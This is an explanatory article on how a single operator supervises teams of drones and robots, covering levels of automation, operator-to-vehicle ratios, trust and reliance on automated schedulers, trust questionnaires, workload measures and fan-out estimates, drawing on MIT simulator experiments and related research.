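# Operator trust and attention when one person supervises a team of robots

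## What the operator of a robot team does

In a team of drones, ground robots or boats, software controls how each machine moves and often assigns tasks to them. The operator sets the team's goals, monitors its progress, and steps in when the software plans badly. Directing automated machines this way, without steering them by hand, is called supervisory control.

*Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, divides the operator's job into five roles taken from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. The operator plans a course of action before the automation starts, instructs the automation, monitors it, intervenes to correct it, and learns from the outcome for the next round. The roles usually come in that order and can repeat many times in one mission. They also depend on one another, since an operator who plans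 and instructs well has less to correct later.

Systems differ in how much the software may do without the operator's approval. Chen and colleagues give a scale of ten levels. At level 1, the person makes every decision and takes every action. At level 5, the computer carries out its own suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6, the operator has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. At level 10, the computer acts alone and ignores the person. Chen and colleagues warn that when automation leaves an operator with nothing to do but watch, the operator can grow complacent and then make mistakes.

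### Steering vehicles and setting goals

Running a single drone involves several jobs at once. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) uses a model with three nested loops of control. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The middle loop is navigation, which means reaching waypoints on time and staying clear of threats. The outermost loop is the mission, including what the camera or other payload should do. Checking the aircraft's health spans all three. Work in the innermost loop takes so much mental effort that a person doing it can hardly run a second aircraft. Anyone in charge of several must therefore leave flight and navigation mostly to software and work in the outermost loop.

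The operator can give orders in two ways. Under vehicle-based control, the operator directs each machine separately, sending one drone to search the harbour and another to follow a truck. Under goal-based control, the operator tells the team what needs doing, and the software decides which vehicle does it and by what route. Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied goal-based control. Its advantage is that the operator's orders increase with the number of tasks, and adding a vehicle doesn't necessarily add to them. Its drawback is that the operator no longer chooses, and may not understand, what any one vehicle does next.

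Systems now in use combine commands to the whole group with manual control of single drones. *Multi-drone control* (2026), from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes software that lets an operator mark an area on a map and then calculates routes for the whole group so that the drones do not collide. The operator takes manual control of individual drones only in the final minutes of the mission. Player and Stoltz's *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* (BVLOS stands for "beyond visual line of sight") describes a similar choice in the system made by the American manufacturer Skydio. One click can make every drone in the air pause, descend or return, and another gives the pilot manual control of a single drone.

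### Why one person for many vehicles

Organisations assign several robots to one operator mainly to reduce staffing. Porat and colleagues point out that fewer operators per aircraft mean lower wage bills and less training, and Player and Stoltz call staffing the first hurdle organisations meet when expanding a drone programme. Armed forces have the same interest on a larger scale. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the US Department of War is developing software to let one operator direct unmanned vehicles of different makes and types, and a Navy official on the programme named lower operator workload as one of its aims.

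In September 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed a single pilot at the Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department to oversee up to four Skydio drones at once. The New York Power Authority received a similar approval in January 2026, followed by 12 more public safety agencies, including the New York and San Francisco police. When a drone at an incident runs low on battery, for example, the pilot can send a second to relieve it, while software handles the flights there and back. The FAA asks applicants to explain how one pilot can supervise several aircraft without reducing safety, and Skydio answers that its software does most of the flying.

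Delivery companies are allowed to assign far more aircraft to each pilot. Raju (2026), in *Wing Drone Delivery*, a presentation by Alphabet's drone company to a regional aviation meeting, listed one pilot for 32 aircraft under Wing's US air carrier certificate and one for 100 under the US rules for small drones. Zipline (2026), a rival, listed an approval for one pilot to 100 aircraft at the same meeting. These are maximums, and a pilot on an ordinary shift may have far fewer aircraft in the air. Raju also listed one pilot for 50 aircraft in Australia, but Nelson (2026), in *Wing quietly axes Australian drone delivery operations*, reported that Wing had stopped delivering there earlier in the year. The US limits may also change. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, wrote on 3 December that the final national rule on flights beyond the pilot's sight was still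 under federal review.

A ratio of vehicles to operators is hard to interpret without knowing how often each vehicle needs the person. At Wing, a delivery requires no human interaction. The aircraft follows a route planned by navigation software, and the system flags faults automatically. A pilot there oversees a service area, which is a different job from hunting for targets with four vehicles. Remote assistance for self-driving taxis is even less like supervisory control. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. These agents answer requests from the cars rather than monitoring them, and a car's software can reject the answer. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven self-driving companies, including Waymo, how often their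 agents help. All seven refused to disclose it, so nobody outside the companies can tell how busy Waymo's 70 agents are.

Some researchers doubt that a higher ratio of robots to operators is the right goal. Porat and colleagues found that one experienced operator could supervise up to 15 aircraft but run missions with only three. They then compared single operators with teams in charge of the same number of vehicles. The teams generally did better, except when the tasks were similar or the search areas overlapped. In those cases, the burden of coordinating outweighed the benefit of extra people. The group eventually designed tools for several operators who share several aircraft.

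### What shapes the operator's decisions

An operator with several vehicles must repeatedly decide whether to leave the software alone. Researchers explain these decisions mainly with four concepts. Trust is the operator's attitude that the automation will help achieve the goal under uncertainty. The matching behaviour, letting the automation act or accepting its output, is called reliance. Workload is the demand that tasks place on the operator's limited mental capacity. Attention is directing that capacity to one vehicle, message or part of the screen at the expense of the rest. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used these three levels in *FleetScape*, which tested professional pilots on fleets of up to 15 simulated drones.

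The four affect one another. An operator who trusts the software checks it less, which leaves more effort for other tasks but makes a bad plan easier to miss.

### The MIT simulator

Much of the experimental evidence on how these concepts interact comes from one simulator, OPS-USERS (Onboard Planning System for Unmanned Vehicles Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance). Clare used it for his thesis, including a 2013 experiment with 48 operators. The simulator runs on a computer, but people have also used its displays to control small real air and ground vehicles.

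The operator supervises four simulated vehicles from a mock command centre: a fixed-wing drone, a helicopter-type drone, an unmanned boat and an armed fixed-wing drone. The first three search a map for hidden targets. When one finds something, an alert prompts the operator to identify it as hostile, friendly or unknown and to give it a high, medium or low priority. One or more vehicles then follow each hostile target until the operator approves a missile launch from the armed drone. Identifying targets and approving launches are the two tasks the software cannot do. The vehicles return to base for fuel without an order.

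Meanwhile, messages arrive in a chat window. Some contain intelligence, and others change the rules of engagement, which set the operator's priorities for the next part of the mission. The software cannot read these rules, so the operator has to adjust the plan when the goals change. In an earlier experiment that Clare reanalysed, 30 people each flew two 20-minute missions, with ten hidden targets per mission and new rules every five minutes.

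The automated scheduler is the software that assigns tasks and routes to the vehicles and proposes plans to the operator. It has no central planner. Each vehicle computes the best plan it can from its own position and shares information with the others, and an auction-like process divides the tasks among them. The method is fast and its plans are provably good, though not optimal. The vehicles plan only a short way ahead, so they tend to search nearby ground and leave remote parts of the map unsearched. Clare also describes schedulers of this kind as "brittle", because they can account for only the factors their designers thought to include.

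The most direct way for an operator to improve the plan is to create a search task by marking a place on the map for the vehicles to search. The operator can also ask for a new plan at any time. When the scheduler finds a plan that scores at least five percent better than the current one, a "Replan" button flashes green and a sound plays. Pressing the button opens a screen that shows the current schedule and the proposed one, with a working copy between them that the operator can change. The screen also shows the area that the current and proposed schedules would each search and the share of high-, medium- and low-priority tasks each would include.

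Here the operator can drag a task that the scheduler has left out into the working copy, and the software tries to build a new plan around it. This sometimes fails because four vehicles cannot do every task. The operator can also change the priorities the scheduler uses to score its plans, for instance after new rules of engagement. The operator then accepts the working schedule or cancels and keeps the old one. Nothing changes until the operator accepts, which puts scheduling at about level 5 on the ten-level scale. The vehicles then receive a list of tasks in order of priority and divide it among themselves. The operator never assigns a task to a particular vehicle, so this is a fairly pure form of goal-based control.

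The main score is area coverage, the percentage of the search area visited by the end of the mission. The simulator divides the map into 4,150 equal-sized cells and counts a cell as searched once any vehicle has passed through it. During the mission, a shaded overlay on the map shows operators which ground is still unsearched.

### The obedient operator

To find out what the software achieves without help, Clare ran a mission with an "obedient" operator who relied on the scheduler completely. This person identified targets, read the chat messages and approved launches as usual, but accepted every proposed schedule unchanged and created no search tasks. The team covered 56.2% of the area.

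The 30 people in the earlier experiment, who were free to intervene, averaged 61.7% under the same conditions, which is 5.5 percentage points more, or about a tenth more ground. The best group, 11 of the 60 missions, averaged 76.6%. Operators in those missions asked for new plans more often and created more search tasks than those in the worst group, but they spent less time on each plan and were not significantly busier overall. This fits the scheduler's known weakness. The vehicles do not plan far ahead on their own, and an operator can compensate by creating a search task in a far corner of the map.

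The comparison is imprecise because the baseline is a single mission. A second obedient run might have scored a few points higher or lower, and the average gain is only 5.5 points. The 76.6% is high partly because Clare selected those missions for their coverage. Without them, the other 49 must have averaged about 58%, barely above the obedient operator's result. Most of the benefit of human intervention therefore came from a small number of missions, and in many of the others the operator added little or nothing.

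The case for stepping in also depends on scoring missions by the area covered. When Clare ranked the missions by targets found instead, he saw no significant difference between what operators did in the best missions and in the worst. Targets move, so the search software sends vehicles back to places where a target may have arrived since the last visit, which leaves less time to search new ground. The case is also specific to this scheduler. Clare acknowledges that frequent intervention can do harm with other automation, because some decentralised planning methods need time to settle after each change.

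## Trust, reliance and calibration

How often operators step in depends partly on how much they trust the software. Most researchers in this field take their definition of trust from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another person. The individual is vulnerable if they stand to lose something when the agent fails, so an operator would not need to trust a scheduler that could never fail.

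Lee and See explain trust and reliance with a sequence from social psychology. Information about the automation leads to beliefs, then an attitude (trust), an intention, and finally an act (reliance). For example, an operator of the MIT simulator might see several sensible plans in a row, come to believe that the scheduler plans well, trust it, intend to accept its next plan and, if nothing prevents it, accept that plan.

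An operator's trust can rest on beliefs about what the automation has done so far, how it works, or why its designers built it. Lee and See call these performance, process and purpose. Trust that rests on only one of them can be fragile. An operator who knows only that the scheduler's plans have been good so far has little reason to keep trusting it after a bad one.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed a rival definition in 1995, which treats trust as an intention, the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The paper *Trust Us* connects the two definitions through risk. A person weighs trust as an attitude against the perceived risk, and the result is trust as an intention. The choice of definition affects how researchers interpret their results. Lee and See warn that anyone who defines trust as an intention or an act will confuse its effects with those of workload, situation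 awareness and self-confidence, which also influence what people intend and do.

### Reliability, self-confidence and compliance

Reliability is how often the automation gets things right. Perceived reliability is how often the operator believes it does, and that belief may be wrong. Trust is different from both, because an operator who correctly believes that a scheduler is right nine times in ten may still not trust it on a mission where one error would be disastrous. Self-confidence is the operator's view of their own ability to do the task. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) uses data from an experiment in which participants controlled four simulated drones with a joystick and looked for threats in the drones' images. The drones' actual reliability was 70%, 80% or 90%. After each trial, participants gave separate ratings of the drones' reliability,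 their own trust in the automation and their confidence.

Researchers also divide reliance into two behaviours. Compliance means acting on an alert or a recommendation, as when an operator presses the flashing "Replan" button. Reliance in the narrow sense means taking the automation's silence to mean that all is well. Patton (2023) draws this distinction in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, a doctoral dissertation at Colorado State University, and calls the behaviour as a whole "dependence", which is what reliance means here. When software misses problems, operators stop relying on its silence. When it raises false alarms, they respond to its alerts more slowly or not at all.

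### The overloaded operator

One of the 48 operators in Clare's 2013 experiment wrote that when a lot was happening, "it was easier to just trust" the scheduler, a case that tests these distinctions.

The operator attributed what they called trust to the effort of checking, which had increased once the mission became busy. Nothing in the comment suggests that the scheduler seemed any better at planning by then. Under Lee and See's definition, the comment is evidence of more reliance, but not of more trust. Clare similarly calls it debatable whether trust had increased, since cognitive overload alone could explain the reliance. Under the definition of Mayer and colleagues, the same behaviour could count as trust, because the operator had become more willing to leave the outcome to the scheduler.

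The operator probably had some trust in the scheduler throughout the mission, because an operator who expected its plans to do harm would have had a reason to check them even when busy. Trust ratings from the quiet and busy parts of the mission would help to show whether that trust changed. If it stayed level while the number of unchecked plans rose, only the operator's reliance changed.

Conversely, Lee and See point out that operators can trust automation and intend to use it, yet lack the time to switch it on. The effect of a heavy workload therefore depends partly on what the system does when the operator does nothing. In the MIT simulator, the vehicles carry on with their current plan, so a busy operator will appear to trust the automation. In systems where someone has to switch the automation on, being too busy to do so may look like distrust.

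### Overtrust, undertrust and automation bias

Calibration is the match between an operator's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the automation's capability. It can lead to misuse, in which people rely on automation that is not capable enough for the task. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of the automation's capability. It can lead to disuse, in which people reject automation that would have helped. Lee and See give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of misuse. The crew did not intervene when the ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

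Such cases are direct evidence about reliance but only indirect evidence about trust, because a crew that fails to check its position may trust the navigation system too much or may have stopped paying attention for some other reason.

Patton describes automation bias, a related idea, as the belief that the automation is good enough, or better than oneself, and so no longer needs close monitoring. She notes that it tends to appear when tasks get harder. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who were generally more inclined to trust machines caught more of the automation's failures. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a test of proneness to complacency detected 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for those who scored low. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the facts.

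Good calibration on average is not enough, and Lee and See add two properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is low if the automation goes from poor to excellent and the operator's trust barely changes. Specificity is how closely trust tracks a particular function or moment. The MIT scheduler divides tasks among vehicles well but neglects remote parts of the map, so an operator with one middling level of trust in the whole system would trust its task assignments too little and its search plans too much. With several robots, low specificity can also mean that one robot's failure lowers trust in the others.

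### Measuring trust

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires, and the best known is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate statements such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive" from 1 to 7. Clare used the scale at the end of his 2013 experiment, with possible total scores from -28 to 44. Subtracting five distrust items from seven trust items would produce that range, so someone who gave the middle answer to every item would score 8. The 43 operators with no military experience averaged 14.3, a little above that neutral score. The five with military experience averaged 0.8, but with so few people the difference was only marginally significant.

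The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in a George Mason University catalogue of scales for human-robot interaction, criticizes how the scale was developed. According to the entry, the scale's creators tested single words, then turned them into statements without reporting how, and may never have tested the statements. They also reported no test of reliability (whether the items give consistent results) or validity (whether the scale measures what it is supposed to). In *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found that the original version of the survey biases people's answers towards positive ratings.

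*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) offers a partial defence of the 12-item trust scale by supplying some of the missing tests. Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and two universities ran four online studies with about 900 people. Participants read descriptions of AI systems, such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant, that performed well or badly, or that showed more or less integrity. Trust scores were much higher for the better systems. The 12 items also agreed closely with one another (Cronbach's alpha was 0.94 or 0.95, where 1 is perfect consistency). The researchers also produced a three-item version that gave similar results. However, the studies did not address the scale's positive bias, and participants never used the systems they rated.

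Researchers also disagree about what the scale measures. In the Australian data, the items formed two groups, trust and distrust. *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version*, which tested a translation on samples of 310 and 508 adults, also found two groups. If distrust is more than the absence of trust, a single total such as Clare's loses information. However, the Australian researchers caution that the grouping could be a side effect of scoring some items in reverse. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) compares the Jian scale with a later one that Chancey and colleagues designed to fit Lee and See's framework, and concludes that the two measure different things. The Jian scale, the field's most popular questionnaire, may therefore not measure trust as described in Lee and See's definition, which is the field's most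 popular.

A twelve-item questionnaire is also too long to give during a mission, so Clare had operators give single ratings of trust as they worked. These ratings did not always agree with the questionnaire. Before the missions, he had given some operators a favourable or unfavourable impression of the scheduler. Among frequent video-game players, the six with the favourable impression reported 35% more trust during the missions than the five with the unfavourable one. The questionnaire at the end showed no significant difference. The effect may have worn off, the two measures may capture different things, or the groups may have been too small.

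Other researchers infer trust from how often operators use the automation or accept its recommendations. Patton objects that this treats an attitude and an act as the same thing. If accepting a plan counts as trusting it, then trust predicts acceptance by definition, and an operator who accepts plans because of overload is counted as trusting. She prefers to record how much operators look at the automation, since those who trust it more tend to monitor it less.

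None of these methods measures calibration directly. A questionnaire score of 14 and a scheduler that covers 56% of the map are measured in different units, so subtracting one from the other can't show overtrust. Researchers can check whether trust rises and falls with reliability, which is closer to what Lee and See call resolution. Reading a high score as overtrust is even riskier when the scale has a positive bias.

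### From trust to reliance

The case for improving calibration depends on three premises: trust drives reliance, reliance should match what the automation can do, and operators can judge what it can do. If all three are true, an operator with well-calibrated trust will rely on the automation for tasks it handles well and step in when it doesn't, and the team will perform better.

The best evidence that trust drives reliance among people supervising robots comes from Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020), in *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*. Thirty-two people supervised a swarm of drones on foraging missions. The swarm recommended whether to collect each potential target, and the researchers varied how reliable its recommendations were. They then used a mediation analysis to test whether reliability affected reliance through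 trust. For this to hold, trust must change with reliability and must still be associated with reliance after controlling for reliability. Trust significantly mediated the effect, and Hussein and colleagues conclude that it has predictive power and is more than a by-product of the interaction.

Still, the researchers controlled the swarm's reliability but could only observe trust. People who noticed that the recommendations were good may have both reported more trust and accepted more recommendations, with neither causing the other. A mediation analysis cannot easily distinguish this from trust leading people to accept more recommendations.

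Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, 2026 series), found no such link. They tested 17 Army aviators who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours. Each flew four five-minute trials of a computer task that combined system monitoring, communications, target tracking and resource management. The aviators could hand any of these jobs to automation, which was 70% accurate in two trials and 90% accurate in the other two. Before the trials, they answered a questionnaire about their general readiness to trust automation, and they filled in the Jian scale after each trial.

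Aviators who were more inclined to trust automation in general also gave higher trust ratings on the Jian scale. But neither score predicted how long they left the automation on or whether they switched it on, with or without a prompt. The type of task mattered much more. Across the 68 trials, aviators chose to hand over resource management in 59 and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. Workload also mattered, with ratings averaging 20.8 when aviators followed a prompt and 15.9 when they ignored one. This fits the overloaded MIT operator, who relied more on the automation when busy, whatever they thought of it. But the prompts appeared when performance dropped, so the aviators who followed them may have been struggling as well as busy.

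Patton's review of earlier experiments suggests that trust and reliance are linked, but only weakly. She collected 25 correlations between people's stated trust and how much they used or obeyed the automation. They ranged from -0.23 to 0.71, with the highest coming from an experiment with six people. The average was about 0.15, so trust accounted for roughly 2% of the differences in behaviour. A study as small as the Army's would very likely miss a correlation of 0.15. With 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, and reliably detecting one of 0.15 would take about 350 people. Repeated trials help somewhat, but the Army result is better evidence against a strong link than against any link.

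The link between trust and reliance looks far stronger when researchers ask people about their reliance than when they observe it. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), a study of people supervising a robot, each extra point of reported trust was associated with an extra 0.63 points of reported reliance. In the first two Australian studies, trust scores and a few other variables together explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use the AI systems. People who have just said they trust a system are likely to say they would follow its advice, but they may act differently during a busy mission.

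Part of the disagreement between the swarm study and Patton's review comes from what each compares. Patton's review compares different people, and finds that those who trust automation more rely on it only slightly more. Hussein and colleagues compared each participant with themselves as the swarm's reliability changed. A cautious person and an enthusiast may rely on a swarm equally despite very different trust ratings, and both may rely on it more when it improves. However, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed experiments that varied reliability and found that trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance did.

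Operators' self-confidence explains some of the variation in reliance on automation that trust does not. In Patton's experiments, which included a simulated warehouse and a search for hostile ships, people used the automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. An operator who moderately trusts an automated scheduler may therefore rely on it heavily or hardly at all, depending on how good they think they are at planning.

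### From reliance to performance

Taken literally, the principle that reliance should follow capability can be bad advice. Suppose software gives yes-or-no recommendations, 80% of them are right, and the operator can't tell which ones. An operator who matches reliance to reliability accepts 80% of the recommendations and reverses the rest, which psychologists call probability matching. The operator will be right 68% of the time: 64% from accepting good recommendations (0.8 × 0.8) and 4% from reversing bad ones (0.2 × 0.2). An operator who accepted every recommendation would be right 80% of the time.

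Overriding the software is worthwhile only when the operator's judgement in that case is better than the software's by enough to justify the time it takes. How much an operator should rely on the software therefore depends on the operator's ability as well as the software's. Patton says that people often overrate their own ability, especially on difficult tasks, and cites several experiments in which a person with an automated aid did worse than the aid would have done alone.

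In the swarm study, as the swarm became more reliable, participants correctly accepted more of its good recommendations but correctly rejected fewer of its bad ones. They may still have made more correct decisions overall, since a more reliable swarm gives fewer bad recommendations. But their trust, however reasonable in general, lacked what Lee and See call specificity, and it made them worse at catching the remaining errors.

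In the Army study, each 10% increase in the use of automation came with about one more point of task score, but higher reliance did not make the work feel easier. In the MIT simulator, however, the obedient operator did worse than the average person who was free to intervene, so relying on the scheduler selectively worked better.

To calibrate their trust, operators have to know where the software is weak, and the evidence on how well they judge its capability is mixed. Patton reports that people notice differences in accuracy, and use a system that is 80% reliable more than one that is 60% reliable, but usually underestimate how reliable automation is. In a study by Ranes and colleagues, Army aviators used the automation about equally at 70% and 90% reliability. The researchers suggest that both levels may have seemed good enough, but the aviators also had only 20 minutes of trials in which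 to learn the difference.

The MIT scheduler is harder to judge because it produces plans rather than right or wrong answers, and an operator who accepts a plan never finds out how the alternative would have turned out. When Clare asked operators who had all supervised the same software how their trust had changed, 42% said it had fallen, 17% said it had risen, 21% said it had done both, and 17% said it had stayed the same. Some had lost trust because the scheduler left out a task or sent a vehicle along a path they did not expect. Clare notes that the scheduler may have been allowing for fuel, speed or some other factor that the operator had not considered.

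Calibration is therefore most likely to improve performance where operators get clear feedback on individual decisions and have time to act on it. Patton doubts that calibrated trust guarantees the right amount of reliance, but gives another reason to calibrate trust. Operators with a heavy workload may have to depend on automation whether or not they trust it. Those who don't trust it are likely to feel more stress and to keep checking it, which leaves less attention for their other tasks.

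## Workload: too much and too little to do

However much operators trust the software, their workload limits how much of its output they can check. Workload is the demand on a person's mental capacity, while task load is the amount of work the mission imposes. In the MIT simulator, task load rises with the number of targets, messages and prompts to replan. Two people can have very different workloads on the same mission. Hart (2010), in the MIT master's thesis *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, notes that someone who is easily overwhelmed may experience a moderate task load as a heavy workload.

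### Three ways to measure workload

Researchers can log how long the operator is busy, usually as utilization, the share of mission time spent on tasks other than monitoring. In the MIT simulator, Hart counted the time operators spent replanning, creating search tasks, identifying targets, approving launches and handling chat messages. Logging doesn't interrupt the operator, but it misses mental work done without a task window open, such as studying the map to work out where a target has gone. It also counts time spent daydreaming in front of the replanning screen as busy.

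A second method is to time how quickly the operator responds to a minor task during the main one, since a slow response suggests little spare capacity. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones and answer questions in a chat box. Military operators already use chat, so the questions fit into the mission. But people also answer slowly when their attention is elsewhere. Operators in Hart's experiment had very little to do, yet those with more required work answered chat messages more slowly. Required tasks took up less than 3% of the time on average, so these operators were very unlikely to be short of time.

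The third method is to ask operators how demanding the work was. The best-known questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), has people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. It records how the work felt, which a log of mouse clicks cannot. However, people usually fill it in after the mission, so their ratings depend on memory and can miss short peaks in workload. People also differ in what they consider busy. In Hart's experiment, the best performer was busy for 15% of the mission and reported feeling busy, while another of the top eight was busy for 17% and did not.

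### How many robots one person can handle

Fan-out is an estimate of how many robots one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance. It depends on two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to get it going again. The basic formula is:

Fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a drone can search alone for 240 seconds and then needs 60 seconds of the operator's time. While it searches, the operator can attend to four other drones for 60 seconds each, so the fan-out is 240 / 60 + 1 = 5.

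This works only if the drones need help one after another. If two need help at once, one has to wait, and a drone may also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs anything. A corrected formula adds the average waiting time (WT) to the interaction time, because a waiting robot does nothing useful:

Fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With an average wait of 20 seconds, the example gives 240 / 80 + 1 = 4 drones. Waiting times grow with the team, so designers have to measure or simulate them for the planned team size.

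Neither formula gives a fixed human limit, because a stricter performance standard shortens neglect time and better software lengthens it. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, note that the limit varies so much with the task, the controls and the robots' behaviour that a universal number is impractical. The formulas suit vehicle-based control better than goal-based control, because they count the time each vehicle needs. They also describe one operator with their own robots, whereas Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson (2023), in *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, describe a shift towards several operators managing a pool of small drones together. They say it remains an open question how those operators will share the work.

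### The 70% rule

An operator working at the basic fan-out limit has no time to spare. In the example, five drones at 60 seconds each fill the whole 300-second cycle. A common rule of thumb sets the limit lower, at 70% utilization, above which performance is supposed to drop. Three drones would keep the operator busy 60% of the time and four would take 80%, so the limit under this rule would be three.

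Queueing theory explains why trouble should start well before an operator is busy 100% of the time. In the simplest model, tasks arrive at random and vary randomly in length. When the operator is busy half the time, a new task waits, on average, as long as an average task takes. At 70% utilization the average wait is 2.3 times the average task length, and at 90% it is nine times. But the wait rises smoothly with utilization, so the model gives no reason to set a threshold at 70%. That threshold has to come from experiments. Hart states it as established, but supports it with three citations and no data.

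*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) reports an MIT experiment on how often software should prompt operators to consider a new plan. Operators used the simulator described earlier. According to Hart's account, 33 people each flew ten-minute missions with prompts every 30, 45 and 120 seconds, or roughly 20, 13 and 5 prompts per mission. Cummings and colleagues found that rapid replanning could cause high workload and worse performance. Operators did best with prompts every 45 seconds.

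This result fits the idea that too much work does harm, but it can't confirm the 70% threshold. Hart puts utilization in that experiment at between 30% and 70%, so it offers little evidence about what happens above 70%.

The prompts also did not fully control how often people replanned. Some operators ignored them and replanned when they chose, and they tended to do worse. Even those who usually followed the prompts replanned more often than asked when the interval was 120 seconds. Cummings and colleagues conclude that operators who ignore prompts and impose rapid replans raise their own workload and limit the vehicles' performance. However, operators chose for themselves whether to follow the prompts, so their worse results may have another cause. People with video-game experience cooperated more with the software and performed better, and their skill with fast-moving screens could explain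 both.

Frequent replanning is not always harmful, since the best missions in Clare's reanalysis involved a lot of it. Any harm may depend on how long each decision takes as well as how many there are.

If operators prefer to work at their own pace, one solution is to let them set it. In *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Maere and Clare (2010) let operators set the interval between prompts to replan. Most changed it, and they favoured particular intervals regardless of the one they started with. More replanning led to more targets destroyed but poorer tracking, so the best pace depends on which result matters more.

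Scheduling aids meant to reduce an operator's workload can also add to it. One version of the software in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment highlighted upcoming periods when several drones would need the operator at once, and recommended schedule changes to relieve them. Operators could ask to postpone a drone's arrival at a target, and approval was almost certain if they asked at least 15 minutes ahead. Given both the recommendations and the option to request delays, operators became fixated on perfecting the whole schedule, which gave them an extra task.

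### Long missions with little to do

Better automation should leave operators with less to do, which brings the risk of having too little. Psychologists often draw the relation between workload and performance as an upside-down U, with performance poor when workload is very low or very high. The idea comes from the Yerkes–Dodson law of 1908, which originally concerned arousal. Hart found good evidence that performance drops when workload is high but little evidence that it drops when workload is low, and designed an experiment to look for the drop at low workload.

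The experiment used a much slower version of the MIT simulator. Missions lasted four hours, vehicles moved a tenth as fast as in the 2010 experiment, and only one new target became available each hour. The software prompted operators to replan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group. They sat three to a room, each supervising their own vehicles, and had snacks, magazines, the internet and one another for distraction. Each received $125, and the best performer won a $250 gift card. Hart tested 39 people and had usable data from 30.

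Required tasks took up an average of 1.9% of the mission, but operators were busy for 11.4% of it because they created extra search tasks, asked for extra plans and edited targets. The three groups had different amounts of required work (task load) but were about equally busy (workload), because operators with almost nothing to do found extra work.

Busier operators found and destroyed targets more effectively, but each additional percentage point of utilization came with about 0.6 points less tracking. Hart attributes this to operators interrupting software that tracked targets well by itself. Frequent video-game players, who had done better in the 2010 experiment, were worse at destroying targets in these long missions. Hart suggests that they were used to constant stimulation, though only ten of the 30 operators played that often.

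Operators were completely distracted 44% of the time on average, but some kept up their performance despite boredom by returning to the screen often. The second-best performer debated politics for much of the mission but still checked his vehicles about 42 times an hour during the debate.

Hart concludes that the upside-down U does not hold for low workload in this kind of work, but the data don't support so firm a conclusion. The three groups were equally busy, so the experiment could not compare levels of workload as planned, and Hart acknowledges elsewhere in the thesis that the results neither confirm nor refute the curve. The remaining evidence is a comparison with the busier missions of the 2010 experiment. More than a third of the operators in the quiet missions destroyed every hostile target, and nobody in the 2010 experiment did. But the operators in the quiet missions had four hours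 to destroy two targets, while the earlier group had ten minutes to destroy five.

The quiet missions produced both the best and the worst scores. Five of the 30 operators destroyed no targets in them, whereas everyone in the busy missions destroyed at least one. That failure rate of one in six matters more than a good average to an organisation that needs every operator to respond when something finally happens.

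### When the team changes size

The experiments described so far kept the number of vehicles fixed. Real teams lose robots to faults and gain replacements, and the workload at one moment may depend on what came before. Hunt and colleagues tested this in two online studies with 34 people in total. Participants watched seven-second clips of a simulated drone swarm in which one drone disappeared. They then named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. In the first study, swarms had 4 to 20 drones, and the number changed by two or stayed the same from one clip to the next. The second study used 8 to 24 drones and changes of up to 16.

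People tended to rate their workload for a given swarm size as high or higher when the previous clip had shown a slightly larger swarm than when it had shown one of the same size. Hunt and colleagues call this "workload residue". After a small increase, ratings were equal or lower, as if people had been eased in. Both effects faded when the swarm size changed by eight or more. Accuracy changed little after small increases or decreases, but it fell after large increases and improved after large decreases.

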